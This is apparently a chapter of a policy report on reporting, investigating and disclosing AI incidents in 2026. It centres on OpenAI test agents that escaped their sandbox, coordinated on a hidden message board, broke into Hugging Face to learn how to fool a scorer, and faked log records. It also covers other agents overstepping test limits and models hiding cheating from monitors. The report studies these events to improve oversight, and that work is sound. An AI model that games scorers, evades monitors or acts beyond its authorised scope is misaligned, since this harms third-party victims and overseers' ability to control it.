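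The European code sets its reporting deadlines by type of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Act's maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which news reports often quote, applies only to prohibited uses of AI.

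### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agents had attacked another company without being told to, but nobody had been killed or hurt, and there was no sign of damage on the scale of a billion dollars.

It is less clear whether the breach fell under the fourth category, deception. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot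 like deceiving the developer's monitoring. California could therefore have argued that the breach counted, but it would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that is very open to interpretation.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for an ordinary theft of customer data, which has its own disclosure law in California. But here the company's own models carried out the attack, and an AI safety law ought to cover that sort of event.

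Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies obey the law, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised totals, which may cover very few reports if the threshold is as high as Snow's answer suggests.

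European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI was required to report its breach.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the breach caused the kind of harm the Act covers. Fischer and Presta say it arguably did not, since it caused no death, infrastructure failure, rights infringement or serious damage to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable and warns that future ones may not be. The code supports that conclusion in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI signed it and it has a deadline specifically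 for cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed the code would have a better argument for not reporting.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers doubt that it applies to a test that went wrong. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company does not have to report anything until its containment has failed.

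Unlike California, the Commission can demand answers. On 29 August, the AI Office first used its power to issue binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, having reportedly judged their voluntary accounts insufficient. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but the Commission says it has only requested information. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

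### Late reports: the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Fischer and Presta write that it then emailed a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the privacy consequences as minor, and the agent does not appear to have obtained personal data. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings rather than wait to finish its investigation.

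OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach and roughly another month to tell anyone in Australia. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second delay, because it runs from when the company learns what happened. The breach seems to fall below the threshold in the American laws, so they would not have shortened either delay. Those laws also direct reports to a state office rather than to the victim, and DIGIT may choose whether to pass a report on to another government.

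Anthropic had a similar problem with detection. In July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department fairly soon afterwards, in early October, but the police still complained about a delay of roughly two months. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish when an incident happens, when a company detects it and when the company reports it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help the victim of a model whose developer isn't looking for incidents, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

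Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review in November 2026, and Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. The government also agreed to consider six obligations for AI companies, including prompt incident reporting and independent model assessment, and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures against harm. These are promises to consider new duties, so Australian law still doesn't require an AI company in OpenAI's position to report sooner.

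### The visa forms and the White House demand

Anthropic disclosed another case itself in October 2026. It had asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

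Nobody was hurt, so the state laws would almost certainly not have required a report. The case is still worth knowing about because an agent that replaces a broken practice page with a live government site could do the same with a bank's or hospital's site. Other developers can check their own test environments for the same weakness.

That month the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must report any incident with their models at once and promptly repair the damage. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. But Fischer and Presta note that no federal statute clearly requires companies to report when their models break out.

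The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as a serious act that an agent takes without instruction and that undermines its operator's limits. An act counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is classed as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The federal definition therefore covers the events that the state laws miss, but compliance is voluntary.

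### Near misses

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as aviation's voluntary system does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counted near misses as incidents, though it noted that experts had not agreed on how to define an AI incident.

The summer's events show why companies should tell one another about failures. The day before OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape did far less damage, but it was an early sign that models can get out of such environments. If other companies had seen similar escapes and shared what they knew, somebody might have fixed the weakness sooner.

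It is hard to decide which near misses developers should have to report. The federal practices define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an agent tries a forbidden command, gets an error message and gives up, that might qualify, and agents may do this constantly. A regulator that receives thousands of these reports could miss an important one. A sensible compromise would require developers to report promptly when an agent gets past at least one safeguard and let them summarize the rest periodically.

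### Training and internal use

GovAI also wants reports of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company. The laws in California and New York do not exclude these incidents. Both states' reporting forms must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The obstacle in both states is that an incident must involve a certain level of harm before the law requires a report. EU law has a harm threshold too, and it also exempts research and testing.

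Developers can fairly argue that a test environment exists so that models can fail in it, and that treating each failure there as an incident would discourage hard tests. This argument doesn't apply once an agent reaches somebody else's system, because the victim has as much interest in knowing about the failure if the agent came from a test as if it came from a product. GovAI adds that companies should make it easier to trace an agent to its developer and should preserve specified records, since a victim may otherwise not know whom to ask.

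### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose information that could be used against them, and GovAI suggests piloting the idea.

In aviation, reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish, whereas the EU's AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law. The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that does not rule out a fine. New York only partly separates receiving reports from enforcement. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), DIGIT must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for penalties.

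A reckless company might report a disaster to a safe harbour scheme just to escape responsibility for it. Aviation schemes avoid this by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from protection. An AI scheme could similarly waive fines for promptly reported near misses while leaving injured people free to sue.

Aviation also protects individuals who report problems, whereas most AI proposals protect companies. An engineer who sees an agent bypass a safeguard is much like a pilot who has flown too low. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer with a lesser concern has no equivalent of NASA, which accepts reports from pilots.

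### Systems outside the frontier laboratories

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Epic's tool for predicting sepsis would fall outside both. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies the burden, and they acknowledged in the statute that models behind the frontier might need a separate law later.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think the need already exists. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to this sort of danger, and would look instead at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

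Developers of open-weight models cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so even an honest developer has little to report. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, which could include the companies that build products on a model and those that run them. That would provide more useful information, but many of the added reporters would have little experience of recognising an incident. They therefore also call for common standards and cheaper ways to report.

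### What news reports miss

Until official reports accumulate, researchers depend largely on a few independent databases of AI incidents. These draw mainly on news stories and other public accounts, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, so they could not have listed the visa applications before Anthropic disclosed them. They also leave out most near misses, as well as harms whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

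Journalists are also more likely to write about the first chatbot to give dangerous advice than the fiftieth, so a drop in stories may mean only that the failure has become familiar. They rarely report how many times a system worked properly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and they seldom include the logs an engineer would need to find the cause. The databases are good evidence that a type of failure exists, but not of how often it happens.

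Companies share some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Under New York's law, which contains part of this idea, anyone will be able to report a suspected incident to DIGIT from January 2027. The office must review what developers send but can choose whether to review a report from the public, even though outside researchers published the German wiki case.

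## Investigation: from incident to fix

A regulator that receives an incident report knows that something went wrong, but usually not why. Somebody still has to find the cause, decide how to remove it and check that the people responsible make the change. American transport investigators have done this for decades, and their method is a fair standard for judging how AI companies handled the failures of 2026.

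### The aviation standard

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The board cannot fine anyone or order a change.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board begin by securing the wreckage and the flight recorders. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA may help, because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides on the probable cause. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

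Independence affects what investigators are willing to write. In its report on TWA Flight 514, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's early descent, but it also criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusion over air traffic terms, which the agency had known about for years. The FAA would have found it harder to write that criticism of itself.

The board addresses each recommendation to a named organisation. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal, and the board keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of the at least 14,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967. That is a high share for a body that cannot compel anyone, but some recommendations took a very long time to carry out. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969,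 the board called for a system that would automatically stop trains before they collide. Railroads finished installing one on the required lines in December 2020.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in a record called a chain of thought, which gives incident investigators a kind of evidence that crash investigators lack. But an incident can be hard to reproduce because a model may respond differently to the same situation the next time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

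METR has proposed a standard for AI that resembles the board's. Independent researchers would first establish the basic facts, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and then judge whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause. The Decoder reports that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

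In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server program made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

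Agents had been misusing the server since the spring. OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report in August:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others later left notes of their own | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
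| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, closed the known route, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Detected nothing suspicious until 19 July |

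The agents got into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Dubach writes that Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later, having already reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

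OpenAI also did not know at first that one of its models had caused the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to some stored Hugging Face credentials, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies were able to make the connection on 20 July because each had kept its own records, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

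Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. Employees saw the message board in May and again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They therefore dealt with a compromised server and not the larger problem, which was that agents were working together to escape their tests.

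### What the investigators found

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team each studied the breach. Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed what the intruders had done in its systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI looked for the causes in how it had trained the models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. One agent in training had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach.

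The test itself made matters worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that they tended to try more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

The outside team consisted of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help the other agents and thought the results would be useful.

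*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also gave a different account of the motive from early reports, which said the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. According to the investigators, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

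The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by keeping the answers offline. But agents trying to deceive a scorer will look for other ways to do it, so a developer also has to deal with the impossible tasks and the training that rewarded cheating.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the recorded result of an action, all apparently in small tests of the technique. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they could not address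 the discrepancy.

### How independent was the investigation?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

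OpenAI was unusually open in some ways. It had planned a two-day visit for the outside team, but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The team first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, including some from the first set, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The larger set led the team to revise and expand their findings.

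The arrangement still depended on the companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot decline the next investigation.

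The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of data. One described an agent's malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have caught one.

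The largest gaps came from the agreed scope. The team did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI had responded or whether its remedies would work. The agreed dates excluded the events in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but because they worked for OpenAI, they were not independent in the way the NTSB is. By METR's own standard, the outside investigation established many of the basic facts and left the root cause and the remedy to OpenAI.

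### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family that it had missed, and shut that down too.

OpenAI also delayed work on other models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was its next major model, and OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the breach and partly because of Astra's abilities.

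The longer-term changes cover security, monitoring, training and emergency decisions. Risky agents must now run inside stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing. Staff are on call at all hours for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

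That rule may be the most valuable change. On 27 June, staff investigated a real warning and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the warning was harmless or stop the test. Better monitoring alone would not have changed their decision.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors by studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. Several other measures, including a tool for shutting down tests across the company, were still in development when OpenAI described them in August.

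OpenAI's experiments with the safeguards used in its products have a similar limit. It found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran them with the instructions and software from those products. But developers deliberately turn some safeguards off to find out what a model could do at its worst, and in those tests the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

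### How a fix can fail

OpenAI's repair in early July dealt with a symptom. Its staff closed the route that the agents had used and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The server could still reach the internet, and many agents still shared it. OpenAI had also trained some of the models while the earlier board was available. The models kept what they had learned after the messages were erased, and they soon built a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

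A second danger is that a fix teaches a model to hide the fault. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model could learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that heavy penalties of this kind produced models that still cheated but no longer revealed their intentions.

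This is a serious danger for anyone who hopes to learn from failures, because the agents' chains of thought were some of the best evidence about the breach. The agents openly discussed their deceptions there, even while faking other records. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. OpenAI also plans wider use of automated judges that discourage bad behaviour during training, and it will need to keep what those judges reward separate from what its monitors read. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

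A good fix can also go unused outside the company that made it. OpenAI did a fair amount to prevent this. It described the breach at Black Hat, a large security conference, reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog and published its technical report. Other developers can use the report's finding that agents probe their surroundings more when a task is impossible or a promised tool does not work, but nobody had to read the report or act on it.

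### Did the lesson spread?

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests. About half of the cases reached an outside party. These figures come from a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He thinks the real number is probably over 80, though that is his own tally.

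Many of the incidents disclosed in autumn took place before July, so the long list of disclosures does not show that companies ignored what happened that month. The table compares the dates of some of these incidents with 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

| Developer | What its agents did | When | Before or after 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered three organisations' live systems during tests | From April | Before |
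| Google | Hacked companies during an outside lab's test | May | Before |
| OpenAI | Broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Before |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Before |
| Anthropic | Submitted visa applications on a real government site | May and August | Both |
| OpenAI | Got past internet restrictions during training | 20 September | After |

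Companies were also slow to notice or confirm some of the older cases. There were delays over the Medicare portal and the police tip, and Google took roughly four months to confirm its incident, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic's search of its own test records after OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence that the lesson spread. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the break-ins Anthropic found back to April. They had a different cause from those at OpenAI. According to TechRadar, Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. In one case a model released a malicious software package, which a security vendor and 14 other systems installed. Anthropic could prevent much of this by checking the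 connection before a test. OpenAI has a harder problem, because many of its agents knew that they were exceeding their task.

The visa applications are a more doubtful sign. They look like the failures OpenAI described, in which an agent cannot reach what it needs and finds a substitute outside the test. Anthropic's model did this in May, and again in August after both companies had made their first disclosures. But OpenAI did not publish its detailed findings until 26 August, so Anthropic may not have had the most useful part of the lesson in time.

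In September, less than a month after OpenAI described its tighter network restrictions, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). This was far less serious than breaking into a company, but it shows that agents could still get around the restrictions.

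OpenAI responded much better this time. It had apparently learned to stop sooner, although it still hadn't learned to contain its agents. It stopped the training run and, within five days, announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. In July, by contrast, it had restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

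No public body is responsible for passing such lessons from one developer to another. In aviation, the NTSB can address a recommendation to the FAA, which can then bind every airline. In Europe, AI companies must report serious incidents, but GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of what the company learned. It recommends that governments require both for sufficiently serious incidents, make developers plan their fixes, and check that developers carry out those plans. This check is what the Hugging Face case most clearly lacked.

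### The federal practices of October 2026

The guidance that NIST published on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fills some of these gaps. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- To prepare, companies give each agent only the access it needs and build ways to shut it down quickly. They assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.
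- To detect trouble, they monitor both the model and the computers around it, and keep the monitors out of the agents' reach. They also plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes where it should not.
- In response, they stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including the model itself and any actions that the system refused. People verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family under investigation.
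- To recover, they rebuild from clean copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened in training, the recovery must not make later misbehaviour harder to detect.
- To report, they inform everyone whose systems the agents compromised and share what they learned with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

OpenAI would probably have handled early July differently under these practices. Senior leaders would have had to accept the risk before the tests resumed on 7 July, and might have learned of the earlier sightings of the message board. Replaying the agents' past behaviour against the rebuilt server might have exposed the remaining weakness, although a replay can test only methods that agents have already used. The advice to use models from another family would have helped the outside investigators,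 who had to rely on a model that had taken part.

The practices encourage companies to work with independent auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but they do not create an investigative body like the NTSB, and a company can choose its auditor or do without one. TechRadar's author also objects that the agencies wrote mainly for developers, although most victims of these incidents were ordinary organisations that were not testing advanced agents. He wants those organisations to keep their own logs where no agent can alter them. His company works in this field and may benefit from this advice, but the Hugging Face case supports it, since the victim's records helped identify the attacker.

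NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and to study what AI developers should log, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that agents may cause harm faster than people can react. In July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers about 30 hours after they got their first batch of working credentials. OpenAI's half-hour rule would have left enough time to stop them, but it might not leave enough time to stop a faster group of agents.

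## How knowledge of a vulnerability is passed on

Whoever finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could safely tell everyone that its agents misbehaved more when a task was impossible, since this was of little use to an attacker. JFrog's engineers, however, needed an exact description of the flaws in Artifactory to repair the program, and an attacker with the same description could have broken into other companies that ran it.

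### Secrecy, publication and deadlines

Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep it secret by telling nobody or only the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. Attackers then have to discover the flaw themselves, and many never will. Secrecy is most attractive when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. But users don't learn of the danger, and a vendor that expects no publicity can put off the repair for years.

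Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details of a flaw immediately. Supporters argue that skilled attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the victims from learning about it. Once it is public, users can switch off the affected feature, and embarrassment pushes the vendor to hurry. Until the patch arrives, though, any attacker can use the flaw.

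The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public. Many finders set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the vendor has no patch. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until an agreed date. The security company Akamai points out in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* that embargoes are not legally binding and work only because the participants want them to.

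OpenAI follows a gentler version when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it reports flaws privately and, with some exceptions, publishes them only with the vendor's or maintainer's explicit consent. OpenAI adopted the policy in June 2025 because it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable, according to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Waiting for consent is considerate towards volunteers who maintain free software, but it creates much less pressure to fix a flaw than a deadline does.

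### What a deadline does

Arora, Telang and Xu studied how long the deadline should be in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body sets a deadline, T, and the vendor then chooses when to release its patch, τ. Hurrying is expensive, so the vendor's cost, C(τ), falls if it takes longer. Customers meanwhile suffer an expected loss from attacks, L(τ, T), which grows while they wait for the patch. It grows faster after the deadline, when any attacker can read about the flaw. In simplified form, society wants the vendor to minimise

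C(τ) + L(τ, T),

but the vendor bears only a share, λ, of its customers' losses, so it minimises

C(τ) + λL(τ, T).

Because λ is normally less than 1, the vendor patches later than society would like.

Suppose a week's delay in patching saves the vendor $10,000 in overtime and costs its customers $40,000 in expected attacks. If the vendor bears a tenth of that loss, the delay costs it only $4,000, so it waits. Publishing the vulnerability might raise the customers' expected loss to $400,000 a week. The vendor's share would then be $40,000, so it would want the patch ready before the finder's deadline. The threat of publication does the most good when the vendor finishes in time and the finder never has to publish an unpatched vulnerability. If the deadline is too short even for a vendor that works hard to meet it, customers face the additional attacks without a patch.

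Arora and his co-authors also considered workarounds, which are ways to reduce the danger before a patch exists. If some users have one, the public body can set a shorter deadline, because early publication harms fewer people. But the users without a workaround can end up worse off.

The evidence supports the main prediction. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied records from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, released patches faster than other vendors.

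Publishing a vulnerability also helps attackers, and a patch reveals the vulnerability it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) examined records of attacks and found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that the public had not known about, then gradually declined. According to Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, attackers routinely compare the old program with the repaired one within hours of a release to see what changed. Users therefore have little time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

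### When publication helps defenders

Deadlines make sense only if publication eventually helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what decides this. They applied the idea of an offense-defense balance to a piece of knowledge. Their main factors are these:

| Factor | Publication favours attackers when | Publication favours defenders when |
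|---|---|---|
| Discovery without publication | Attackers would not have found it themselves | Attackers would have found it anyway, but defenders would not |
| Ability to use it | It includes a ready-made tool that needs little skill | An attack still takes skill or money that few attackers have |
| Effort on solutions | Few people will work on a defence | The news draws many people to the problem |
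| Existence of a solution | The weakness is fundamental to the system | A small change removes it |
| Spread of the solution | Many people must each make a costly change | One party can fix it for everyone, or updates install themselves |

Publishing a technical description of a flaw helps moderately capable attackers most. A competent criminal gang can use the description even if it could not have found the flaw itself, whereas a government's hacking unit may find the flaw without help and a beginner may not understand the description. Good AI models help more people find flaws themselves, which makes secrecy less protective. They also help more people turn a bare description into an attack, which makes publication more dangerous.

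Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher considering a risky publication should ask which rule the whole field should follow. Researchers sometimes say that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every researcher in the field could use it.

Ordinary software flaws do well on most of these factors. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks or give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of computer security, the field he had trained in.

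Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers were making a similar mistake by borrowing disclosure norms from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 and described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Critics drew on the same field, and one of two master's students who reproduced the model pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. But text and voice generators often exploit useful social habits. Criminals had already stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice.

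Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open research, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. Since they wrote, AI models have become able to find serious software flaws. The conditions that made disclosure safe for software have also changed, and a case in October 2026 tested those conditions.

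### The PHP flaws

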